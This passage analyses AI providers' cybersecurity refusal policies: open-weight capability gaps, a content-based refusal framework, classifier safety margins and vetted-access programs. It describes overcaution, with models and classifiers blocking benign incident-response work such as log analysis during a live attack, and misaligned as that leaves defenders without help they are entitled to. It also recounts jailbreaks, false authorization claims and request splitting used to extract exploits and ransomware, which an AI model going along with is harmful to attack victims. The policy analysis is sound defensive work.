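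All this patching burdens incident responders. October 2026 had so many critical disclosures that people began calling it Black October. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, cites a report that responders were under strain and takes this as a sign that the system is working. That may be right over a year or two, but an overstretched team has less time for the intrusion it is handling now.

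### The argument from open-weight models

An attacker refused by one model can use another. If a free model were equally skilled, H in the first section's formula (the extra harm from helping one attacker) would be close to zero, and refusing would protect almost nobody. Uren (2026) argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that the dispute over access to Anthropic's strongest model no longer mattered much because open-weight models had progressed.

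The strength of this argument depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones, which only their providers can run. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated the gap on October 16 for Epoch AI, using an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The leading closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 171. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests. The index also began as a collection of mostly exploit-building benchmarks, so the estimate is better evidence about writing exploits than about running a whole attack.

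Other measurements mostly agree. AISI put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The lower figure came from single tasks and the higher one from ranges. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, found that the gap was still about the same. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in October, matched a closed model from June on three new ranges with stronger security than AISI's early ones.

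Being a few months behind can still mean a large difference in skill. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. It ranked GLM-5.2 below Claude Opus 4.8 on cyber skills, although the report Fortune cited had rated them equal. In July, an earlier Kimi model scored 32.2% in British and American testing, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models, according to Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

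The open-weight models do whatever offensive tasks they can when asked. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it. Kimi K3.1 Pro also refused nothing in AISI's December tests. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot had announced a reduction in the model's offensive abilities, but those that remained were enough to match Claude Mythos 5 running without safeguards.

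Open-weight models also reduce D, the loss from refusing a defender, because defenders can download them too, as Hugging Face did. If H and D fell in the same proportion, the share of attackers that a provider should tolerate would not change. During a live attack, D probably falls less than H, because an intruder can spend a month setting up a model beforehand, whereas a responder who is refused has to find hardware, install the model and learn its weaknesses while the intrusion continues.

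### The case for refusing anyway

The main reply is that half a year is long enough to be useful, because defenders with access to the strongest closed models can find and patch flaws before attackers have an equally capable free model. AISI treats the gap as a short window in which to prepare.

Faster patching helps only if the patch reaches users before an exploit does. Open-source projects often publish a security fix before users receive the updated program, which gives attackers a starting point for an exploit. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 such fixes for Firefox, which has more than 200 million users. The model produced working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Because the model was open-weight, no provider could have refused the requests.

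The open-weight argument undermines refusals of routine work much more than refusals of the most advanced offensive work. GPT-5.6 Sol never finished Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra, one generation later, finished it every time. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Claude Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest range. A provider that refuses to let a stranger use GPT-6.2 Astra against a hardened network withholds a capability that person can't download. But refusing to explain a command from an infected server's log withholds almost nothing, because any open-weight model of the past year could probably explain it.

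Defenders of refusals also say that refusals make attacks harder and more expensive for less skilled attackers. The Frontier Model Forum reports that its members' danger thresholds focus on these people, who gain the most from expert help. The extra expense is small. AISI calculated that a long range run would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, puts Kimi K3.1 Pro's attacks at about $42 per successful run. Setting up the software that lets a model carry out an attack is probably a bigger obstacle for a beginner, but AISI's tests can't measure it because AISI's own experts do the setup.

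### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

For most of the year, officials warned of AI-assisted attacks more often than they observed them. In September, Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders could. By then, attacks had not risen in line with the record number of patches, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). On November 3, the agency's experts still hadn't seen exploitation rise in line with the number of newly found vulnerabilities.

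Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Both November statements can be true, because the later one concerns attacks that used only old weaknesses. The attackers' tools gave them no abilities that a typical attacker lacked before, but changed the speed, scale, persistence and cost of attacks. The attackers used automated frameworks that security professionals had built for authorized testing, together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers."

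This is good evidence for the open-weight argument. Attackers did considerable damage using publicly known weaknesses and models that no provider can supervise. Stricter refusals at OpenAI or Anthropic would not have stopped an attack that ran on a downloaded model.

The mention of resellers supports the opposite conclusion. Some attackers pay criminals for access to hosted models when they could download a model for free, so hosted models must still offer them something, whether skill or convenience. Their requests also still go through the provider's safeguards, where a refusal can stop them. If attackers are using only old weaknesses, they may not have the most advanced skills yet, which is what restrictions on the strongest models should achieve. But attackers may equally be ignoring new weaknesses because the old ones still work.

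The NCSC's statement counts more against the claim that defenders use the gap to patch. Many defenders had evidently left known weaknesses unfixed for a long time, and another six months might not have changed that.

### The speed of a response with and without a model

To judge how much harm a refusal does during an attack, a provider would need to know how much faster responders work with a model than without one. None of the tests above measures this. The ranges have no defenders, and the defensive benchmarks count correct answers without a human team for comparison.

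The remaining evidence is a few reports from interested parties. Hugging Face's figure of hours instead of days is the company's own estimate, and no second team analyzed the same log by hand for comparison. OpenAI quotes a customer, the security company SpecterOps, as saying that its researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to finish in under a day work that earlier models had not solved in weeks. That work was vulnerability research, and the comparison was with older models, so the report gives little idea of how much a responder gains from using a model instead of none.

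A direct experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could replay the same intrusion for three groups of similar teams and record how long each team took to contain the attack and how many backdoors it missed. The first group would have no model, the second would have a model, and the third would have one that refuses as often as today's hosted models do. The difference in containment time between the second and third groups would be the delay caused by refusals.

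## Deciding by the content of the request

Since anyone can claim to be defending a network, a provider could ignore what users say about their purpose and judge each request by what anyone could do with the answer. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) develop this idea in detail in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*. Most of them work at Irregular, the testing company behind FrontierCyber.

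### Two requests for the same actions

They begin with two requests that give the model credentials for an Amazon cloud account and ask it to find stored files with names containing words such as "password," download them, and erase the last 24 hours of audit logs. Three leading models refused the version with an openly malicious preamble and complied with the other, although both would do the same damage to the account's owner.

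The more serious mistake was complying with the second version. After a breach, a responder might well search the company's storage for exposed passwords, but would have little reason to erase the logs, which are evidence. The models apparently responded to the user's tone rather than the content of the request.

Linder and colleagues conclude that a refusal should depend on the technical substance of a request and not on its stated purpose. This goes a little too far. Attackers and defenders both claim good intentions, so such a claim is weak evidence, but hardly anyone except an attacker or someone testing the model says they plan to steal passwords. A provider could reasonably ignore claims of good intent and still take stated malicious intent seriously.

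### The five dimensions

To judge the substance, experts rate each request on five scales.

| Dimension | What the experts rate | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack's total work the model would do | None or almost none, minimal, meaningful, full or nearly full |
| Offensive risk | The harm to expect if the user is an attacker | Negligible, low, medium, high, critical to catastrophic |
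| Technical complexity | The expertise that a correct answer demonstrates | Non-expert, apprentice (1–3 years' experience), practitioner (3–10), expert (10 or more) |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve the user's defenses | Negligible, moderate, significant, essential |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users send such a request | Extremely rare, quite uncommon, occasional, quite common, extremely common |

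The examples for contribution all start from a company's private code. Checking it for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack, and checking it for common security flaws contributes a little. If the user also wants exploits for those flaws, the model does the main technical work. If the model must then find vulnerable targets online and attack them, it does nearly everything. The model's contribution depends on how much work is left for the attacker, which may be a lot even when only one step remains.

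When experts assess offensive risk, they assume the worst about the user and consider how far the harm could spread, how quickly it would occur, whether anyone could reverse it and how likely the victim is to notice. One example is a request with three instructions for a hospital's backup power system. Two are ordinary maintenance, but the third delays the switch to emergency power if a particular employee's account is no longer active, so firing that employee could kill patients. A model that judged this request by its polite administrative language would probably miss the danger.

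Technical complexity can raise both the risk and the benefit of answering. A simple answer gives an attacker little that a web search wouldn't, while a difficult one could give a beginner the abilities of a specialist. But a difficult answer is also more useful than a simple one to a small company that has no specialist.

Work that looks hostile can have a high defensive benefit, since defenders attack their own systems to test them. The experts' examples of a significant benefit include searching a network log for signs of intrusion and reporting the suspicious addresses and times, which is everyday incident response.

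It helps to consider how common a request is when deciding whether to refuse it. Refusing a common request inconveniences more people, and a very unusual request is weak evidence of bad intent. Linder and colleagues stress that this evidence is only weak, because plenty of legitimate maintenance is also rare.

These ratings can distinguish requests that older classifications group together. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalog of attackers' techniques, has one entry for scripts that run automatically when a machine starts or a user logs in, whether the request is to set this up on Windows or on a Cisco network device. The experts rated the Windows request as low risk, apprentice level and quite common, because administrators do this routinely. They rated the Cisco request as medium risk, expert level and quite uncommon, partly because such devices are less able to detect intruders.

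### From ratings to a decision

The provider uses the ratings to estimate an answer's value to attackers and to defenders. The value to an attacker is the increase in the attack's chance of success multiplied by the harm if it succeeds. The contribution and complexity ratings together indicate the increase, and the offensive risk rating indicates the harm. The value to defenders is roughly the defensive benefit multiplied by the frequency. If an answer could serve several kinds of attack, the provider can average the estimates or use the worst one.

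A provider then turns the ratings into a decision tree, a series of questions that ends in an answer or a refusal. Linder and colleagues give three trees and recommend none of them. The strictest uses only two of the five dimensions, and the model answers if the offensive risk is low and the defensive benefit is at least moderate. The other two trees use all five. The table shows the outcomes for some of the paper's combinations of ratings.

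| Contribution | Risk | Complexity | Benefit | Frequency | Loose tree | Middle tree | Strict tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Low | Practitioner | Significant | Quite common | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| Meaningful | Medium | Apprentice | Significant | Quite common | Answer | Answer | Refuse |
| Meaningful | Medium | Apprentice | Significant | Quite uncommon | Answer | Refuse | Refuse |
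| Meaningful | Medium | Expert | Significant | Quite common | Answer | Answer | Refuse |
| Meaningful | Medium | Expert | Moderate | Quite common | Answer | Refuse | Refuse |
| Meaningful | High | Expert | Negligible | Quite uncommon | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The strict tree would be nearly useless to a security team. The model would refuse to review a company's domain name settings and suggest safer ones, because a mistake in those settings could do moderate damage. The paper acknowledges that this tree would block many legitimate requests. Its worked examples also seem to contain a mistake, since they mark a request with low risk and moderate benefit as refused even though it satisfies the rule as described.

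The loose tree has the opposite problem. It leads the model to agree to change a network's monitoring so that transfers to a certain range of addresses outside business hours no longer raise alerts. An administrator might want this because the nightly backup sets off false alarms, but during an intrusion, the intruder wants the same change to hide their own transfers.

The model would refuse both versions of the cloud storage request under the strict and middle trees. The loose tree might allow both, since it allows a harder request with similar ratings. Both versions would get the same decision in either case, but under the loose tree the model might steal passwords for someone who had just announced a plan to steal them.

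The frequency dimension could hurt incident responders in particular. Under the middle tree, the model answers a request with medium risk and significant benefit if it is quite common and refuses if it is quite uncommon. Much of what a team does during an intrusion is uncommon. A company may disable every administrator account at once only once in its history, and that request matters more then than any routine one.

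The provider needs to know the share of attackers among the people who send a request, which was p in the first section's formula. A request can be rare among honest users and still come almost entirely from them, because attackers send it even less often. Linder and colleagues suggest adding the expected frequency of illegitimate use as a dimension and say that the ratio between legitimate and illegitimate use may matter more. That would be a considerable improvement for responders, but it would still leave out urgency, since the defensive benefit of a request is rated the same during an attack as at any other time.

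### Anthropic's four categories

Providers have to train a classifier on a written policy. The one Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5 sorts security work into four categories by type of activity.

| Category | Examples | What the classifier should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, building or debugging malware, command and control, tampering with logs, sending stolen data out of a network | Block everything |
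| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, gaining extra privileges, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to people it knows to be legitimate |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
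| Benign use | Incident response, log analysis, threat hunting, reverse engineering malware, installing patches, secure coding | Allow |

Anthropic's reasoning resembles that of Linder and colleagues. It prohibits activities that help attackers far more than defenders, while admitting that defenders regularly use some of them. The cloud storage request would be prohibited because it includes erasing logs. A list of activities is easier for users to understand than five scales, and probably easier for a classifier to learn. But the list groups requests much as MITRE ATT&CK does, so the Windows and Cisco requests could easily end up in the same category.

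One of the boundaries changes over time. Finding a software flaw is high risk if only Fable 5 can find it and low risk once other widely available models can, a rule that takes account of the argument from open-weight models. By September the rule had changed further. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says that the model may look for flaws in source code for any user.

The benign category contains the entries that matter most during a live attack. Anthropic describes these activities as having "little-to-no chance for abuse" and says any blocks on them are likely false positives. By Anthropic's own standard, Fable 5 made an error when it refused Hugging Face's work.

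Other users besides Hugging Face have run into such errors. SC World reported that Valentina Palmiotti of IBM complained, when Fable 5 came out in June, that it rejected anything tangentially related to security, even reading a blog post. Another researcher, Matt Suiche, found that the words "write secure code" triggered the safeguards, although secure coding is on the benign list. CSO quotes a SANS Institute researcher with the same complaint about routine incident response. These anecdotes come from people who were looking for the limits, and they don't show how often such errors occur. But they are consistent with Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, which describes the classifiers as triggering when they "detect topics related to cybersecurity." Detecting a topic is much cruder than working out which of four categories a request belongs to.

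Some requests are hard to classify. Reverse engineering malware is benign and debugging it is prohibited, presumably because debugging means making it work. But analysts often run a captured sample inside a program called a debugger to see what it does, and many samples crash outside the network they were written for. An analyst who asks how to get one running is doing benign work, but the request looks like a request for prohibited debugging.

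### The safety margin

Most wrong blocks on benign work fall within the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that Anthropic deliberately blocks as a precaution. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives two reasons for having this margin.

The margin catches harmful requests that look a little more innocent than they are. It also protects against jailbreaks, which are unusual prompts that get around a model's safeguards. A weak jailbreak may only get the model to answer requests within the margin, where the answers are fairly harmless. Without the margin, the same jailbreak might produce something dangerous.

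In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Three days after the model's release, the US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic then gave the same task to other models, and every one it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, so the jailbreak had given attackers nothing new. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it acknowledges that this classifier flags harmless coding and debugging more often than before.

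The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The attack on Hugging Face began just over a week later, so the company's investigators probably ran into the classifier soon after it became stricter.

A textbook calculation with invented numbers shows why a margin blocks so many innocent people. Suppose a model receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 (1%) are malicious. A classifier that catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest would block 95 malicious requests and 495 legitimate ones.

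About five in six of the blocked requests are therefore harmless, although the classifier is right about 95% of harmless requests and 95% of malicious ones. There are 99 harmless requests for every malicious one, so even a small error rate on harmless requests produces many wrong blocks. If only one request in a thousand were malicious, the same classifier would make about 53 wrong blocks for each correct one.

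The provider should choose the size of the margin by looking at what the last increase adds. Suppose a narrower margin catches 80 of the 100 malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, which is 99 requests. Widening it stops 15 more malicious requests and blocks 396 more harmless ones, or about 26 for each malicious request stopped. In the first section's terms, the wider margin is worthwhile only if H, the extra harm from helping one attacker, is more than about 26 times D, the loss from refusing one harmless user. The protection against jailbreaks would lower that figure somewhat.

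For most users, D is small. When Fable 5 blocks a security request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, so a programmer usually gets a slightly worse answer. A responder during an intrusion has more to lose, and the older model may refuse too, since both Opus and Fable models refused to help with Hugging Face's work.

An average error rate can also hide how often responders are wrongly blocked. Suppose that 100 of the 9,900 harmless requests come from people pasting in attack logs, and that the classifier blocks 60 of those. If it blocks 4.4% of the other 9,800, the overall rate of wrong blocks is still about 5%. A provider that watched only the overall rate would not notice that most requests from teams under attack were being blocked.

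The margin has since become less of a burden. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the new cyber safeguards intervene about 60% less often than the earlier ones in an average session with Claude Code, its coding agent. Part of this drop comes from the decision to allow the search for flaws rather than from a more accurate classifier. Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5, according to its system card, because Anthropic wanted a wider margin for a more capable model. In November, Fable 5.2 cut cyber blocks by about another 60% in early testing, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), and Anthropic considers its safeguards just as robust as before.

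These are large improvements, but in the invented example, 60% fewer wrong blocks would leave 198, still two for every correct one. The published figures don't separate incident response from other security work, so they don't show whether a model would now analyze the log for a team in Hugging Face's position.

### Requests split into innocent parts

Judging each answer by how much of an attack it would do works badly when an attacker splits the work into many small requests. If a provider refuses any answer that does more than a third of the work, an attacker can still get all of it done with four answers that each do a quarter. Linder and colleagues call this splitting "request segmentation". Their main example is GTG-1002, a group whose AI-run espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in 2025. They believe many of the group's requests would have rated low individually but together supplied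 decisive parts of an attack.

Splitting an attack into smaller requests requires knowing which parts it needs and how they fit together, so refusing the larger requests still stops beginners. But Linder and colleagues also argue that a small number of highly capable attackers cause a disproportionate share of the harm. These attackers are the best able to split their requests, so judging one request at a time protects least against them.

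To address this, the paper recommends adding controls that assess many requests together. Like the account monitoring that providers already do, these controls can mistake a responder for an attacker when the responder is tracing an intrusion.

The framework ignores the earlier conversation as well as the user's stated purpose, which can also count against honest users. A responder might spend an hour working through alerts and logs with a model and then ask for a script that disables forty accounts. Judged alone, the script looks like sabotage. An intruder could fake that conversation, but inventing several hundred consistent log entries takes far more effort than typing a sentence about being under attack. The conversation is therefore better evidence than a stated purpose.

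### Experts who disagree

This approach depends on the ratings, and experts don't always agree on them. Some contributors to the framework thought that extracting data from NTDS.dit, the file where a Windows network keeps its users' password data, took a practitioner's skill, while others thought an apprentice could do it. Linder and colleagues recommend asking several experts and combining their ratings.

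That disagreement might not matter much. In the worked examples, changing only a request's level from apprentice to expert doesn't change the decision under any of the three trees. Changing its frequency can, and the authors describe expert ratings of frequency as highly subjective, because each expert goes by the companies where they have worked. The authors think frequency ratings should come from collected data. Providers have that data in their own traffic, but they would first have to work out which users were legitimate.

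The framework also lacks a test of whether it works. Its developers looked for pairs of similar requests that seemed to deserve different decisions, then adjusted the dimensions until they separated each pair. They did not train a classifier on the ratings, and they do not report how often the experts agreed or how many defenders and attackers would be refused under each tree. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a summary for general readers, calls the result a synthesis of expert judgment "rather than objective measurement." The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that the approach resolves inconsistencies in the behavior of current models, but the paper shows only that experts who ignore the preamble give the same ratings to two identical requests.

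### Evidence that contains an attack

The content of a request includes everything the user pastes into it, and most of a responder's request may be material quoted from the attack.

Linder and colleagues rate what the model would do if it complied. On this point their approach is better than the safeguards that Hugging Face encountered. Explaining a log, even an alarming one, does little of an attacker's work and helps the defender a great deal.

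A provider could keep a classifier from reacting to the quoted material by having it judge the question separately from the attached file, or by screening the answer instead of the request. Anthropic screens both requests and answers. Screening answers has limited benefit because a good incident report quotes the commands it explains.

A provider also cannot simply exempt quoted material, because someone developing malware could present an unfinished program as evidence and ask why it crashes. A fair test would be what the answer adds to what the user already has. A timeline helps the defender understand the attack, and a list of stolen credentials shows which ones to replace. A corrected version of the program would give the user working malware, so the model should refuse to write it.

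Some cases are hard to decide even with this test. Hugging Face's investigators needed readable copies of the attacker's encrypted payloads. Those copies would have been of little use to the attacker, who had the unencrypted originals, but they could be very useful to another criminal who had found the same files and couldn't decipher them. That criminal would send the model the same files and the same question as the investigators.

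## Deciding by who is asking

When a provider can't tell an investigator from a criminal by the content of a request, it may prefer to decide whether to help based on who is asking and what they have permission to do.

### Claims of authorization

Users can state these facts in the prompt, but so can attackers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the attackers in the 2025 campaign that Linder and colleagues discuss told Claude it was working for a legitimate security firm on defensive tests. They targeted about thirty organizations and breached a few. They also split the work into innocent-looking pieces, so the case doesn't show how much the false claim achieved by itself.

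A user's claim that their work is authorized is evidence of honesty only while attackers make it less often than defenders do. If 1% of the people who send a certain request are attackers, and 60% of both attackers and honest users make the claim, attackers still make up 1% of those making it, so the provider learns nothing from it. The claim takes only one sentence to make, so attackers would start making it as soon as it worked. It may not help honest users either, since there was no sign that it helped the students in the defense competition.

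A statement of authorization can also specify which systems the user means to work on, which helps the model detect later requests outside that scope. If the statement is false, it puts the customer in breach of the provider's rules. OpenAI's policy on cyber abuse, for example, covers malicious work "in excess of granted authorization" as well as work with no authorization. But the model still has to assess whether the statement is credible.

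The alternative is trusted access, in which the provider checks identity and purpose outside the conversation. A check helps if attackers fail it more often than honest users. If it admits 90% of honest applicants and 5% of attackers, the share of attackers falls from one in 100 applicants to about one in 1,800 admitted users. Under the first section's formula, answering would then do more good than harm as long as helping one attacker did less than about 1,800 times the harm of refusing one defender, compared with 99 times without the check.

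These invented numbers make the check look somewhat better than it is, because attackers have more reason than most people to apply for a model with fewer safeguards, and each one who gets access can do more harm with it.

*I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) compares trusted access with the "know your customer" rules for banks. A bank confirms who a customer is, learns what that customer's normal activity looks like, and examines risky customers more closely. Helton, a red teamer, wonders whether Anthropic adopted similar checks out of concern for safety or to protect itself in court if someone uses its models in a crime.

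A thorough identity check can show that a person works for a security company, but not that the owner of a particular server has agreed to today's test. The provider needs to know both, and mostly has to rely on the customer's promise for the second.

### From selected partners to open applications

The public could not apply for access to the first restricted releases. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organizations responsible for some of the world's most critical software. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release. According to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the aim was to let these organizations find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model.

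In June, Anthropic added 150 organizations in 15 countries to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to about 200. The new organizations worked in fields such as power, healthcare and communications, and Anthropic declined to name them, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says a general release would need safeguards that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Glasswing was mainly a program for finding vulnerabilities, so it offered little to a company that was already under attack and not in the program.

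Anthropic also ran an early version of its Cyber Verification Program, which loosened the safeguards on its ordinary Opus and Sonnet models for vetted users. In October it merged the two programs into three tiers, as Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. OpenAI had divided its program, Daybreak, into two tiers in August.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

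Daybreak Blue, the tier OpenAI recommends for most defenders, covers incident response, malware analysis, secure code review and checking that a patch works. Companies, governments and individual adults can apply for it, although a company's administrator has to submit its application. Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments and vulnerability research, and normally only approved organizations can get access.

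OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, intended use, risk, and "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem," and buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval. The last criterion probably favors a well-known security company over a small manufacturer that only wants to protect its own network.

What approval unlocks depends on the model. These were the rules in late November 2026:

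| Model | Without approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organization also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
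| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

A responder with Blue therefore has to choose between the newest models, which refuse them as often as any other customer, and older ones that refuse less. An older model is probably good enough for reading a log. The restriction also makes sense for OpenAI, because the newest models would help an attacker more. But it makes Blue less useful to independent responders, who can't apply for Red.

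After approval, an administrator must enable Daybreak for particular users or projects. In the Codex app, each user must then also turn on a toggle that is off by default. If the system still blocks clearly defensive work, OpenAI asks the customer to send its support team the exact message, the model, the time and a short description of the task.

OpenAI also monitors approved accounts and requires customers to sign legal statements about their use. Since September 1, individual users have needed hardware security keys, small devices that prove the person logging in is the account's owner. Approval doesn't include zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no copy of a customer's requests.

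### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's tiers divide the work in a similar way, with a third tier for tests on critical infrastructure.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Incident response, malware analysis, building detection rules, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorized penetration tests, developing exploits and attack tools | Authorized attacks on systems such as power grids and bank transfer networks |
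| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Organizations, for up to 25 users |
| Security conditions | Multi-factor login; API keys replaced at least every seven days | Also phishing-resistant login, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing traffic and background checks | Also single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; the US government takes part in the review |

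An individual applying for Defense Access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization also provides its legal name, address and registration number, and describes its security work. Red Team Access requires much more. A small testing firm without a recognized accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and supply a recent report or client reference. In-house and government red teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This confirmation is the closest either program comes to checking authorization for a particular job, but it relies on the applicant to tell the truth.

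Some requests are blocked in every tier, even for customers who have passed every check. These include requests for help with mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working) or extortion, and "any request with stated malicious intent."

Helton's experience suggests that an access program can loosen more restrictions than the provider intends. In April, under an earlier version of the program, Anthropic approved Helton within a few days. The approval covered dual-use work but not writing ransomware. Helton then asked Claude Opus 4.7 for ransomware and, according to the post, got it. Anthropic has since rebuilt the program, so this is weak evidence about the current tiers.

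It is somewhat unclear who needs Defense Access. In its policy for Fable 5, Anthropic listed incident response as benign work that its classifiers should allow for everyone. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) described safeguards on its generally available models that block "most cyber work," and the company now lists incident response among the uses of Defense Access. Anthropic still tells ordinary customers that they can review code, patch known problems and sort security alerts without joining.

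These statements can all be true if the policy permits incident response but the classifiers often block it by mistake. But a security team that had read only the earlier list would have seen no reason to apply.

In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, the blogger and security researcher van de Meer (2026) describes such a mistake. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped an answer and handed over to an older model in a session that van de Meer did not consider offensive. The classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files and search results, so something van de Meer never typed may have triggered them. The program's application required an ID, a description of the work and public evidence, for which van de Meer used the blog. Van de Meer seems to have received access the same day, and still thinks Anthropic is right to restrict this kind of work.

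Anthropic normally requires members to let it keep their data to look for misuse. This is awkward for incident responders, whose logs may contain passwords and customers' personal information. Organizations that already have an exemption for Anthropic's strongest models can keep that exemption for internal work, and the company plans a system to let eligible customers store the data themselves.

### Applying during an attack

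A company might discover an intrusion on a Friday evening, find that its usual model won't read the logs, and apply for Defense Access that same evening. If Anthropic meets its target and counts weekends, the decision will come on Sunday evening. The attack on Hugging Face ran from a Thursday to the following Monday, so even if Hugging Face had noticed it and applied at once, approval would have come in time for only part of the attack.

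A two-day wait does less damage to the rest of the response, which can last weeks or months. Access that comes too late to help contain the attack can still save investigators a lot of work.

Getting access can also take longer than the published targets. An applicant can't edit the form after submitting it. Approval doesn't carry over between a company's Claude account and its Claude Console account for developers, so a company that applies from the wrong one has to apply again. A rejected applicant has to wait seven days before applying again. On Anthropic's individual and Team plans, access turns on automatically, but on its Enterprise and developer plans an administrator must first assign it to a role or workspace. Customers who want a Mythos model through a cloud provider wait about five more business days.

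The company's administrators may be hard to reach on a Friday night, or the intruder may have locked them out of their accounts. The application is also harder to trust at this point, because an intruder who controls an administrator's email could apply in the company's name. Requiring a photo ID and a live selfie would make that more difficult, but the risk is still a good reason for a provider to be wary of speeding up applications from organizations that have just been hacked.

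Many victims hire an outside response firm instead. Under Anthropic's rules, the firm's approval to join the program doesn't cover work for clients. After joining, the firm has to get separate approval for each service it offers, which takes about another week. A firm that hasn't joined yet would need around nine days in total. Once approved, its staff can use Claude on the client's behalf, but the client may receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed.

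OpenAI allows approved users to work on systems they don't own if the owner has given explicit permission. It also prohibits extending Daybreak to customers and sends firms with outward-facing work to a partner program. These rules don't make entirely clear how they apply to a consultant working on a client's network. The consultancy TrustedSec joined the partner program in October and announced that it would use Blue and Red in its client services where OpenAI approved. An unprepared victim can probably get help faster by hiring a firm that already has these approvals than by applying for its own.

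Neither company's help page describes an emergency route. After the Hugging Face attack, Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, argued in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) that no frontier provider offered legitimate incident responders a verified way around the safeguards.

That claim was slightly too strong. OpenAI was already giving vetted defenders a less restricted model for studying malware, and Anthropic's earlier program covered Opus models, though not Fable. Blue and Defense Access now explicitly include incident response. But they mainly help organizations that applied before the attack, so Kelley and Hugging Face's advice to keep a vetted local model as a backup still holds.

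OpenAI has made exceptions, such as bringing Hugging Face into its trusted access program after the attack. Following attacks on US water systems, it offered the affected states and utilities Daybreak access, technical help and up to $1 million in free use of its models, according to *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). The utilities used this to check their code and settings and to test patches while the water kept running. A small company can't count on such an offer, because OpenAI chose whom to help after the attacks had drawn national attention.

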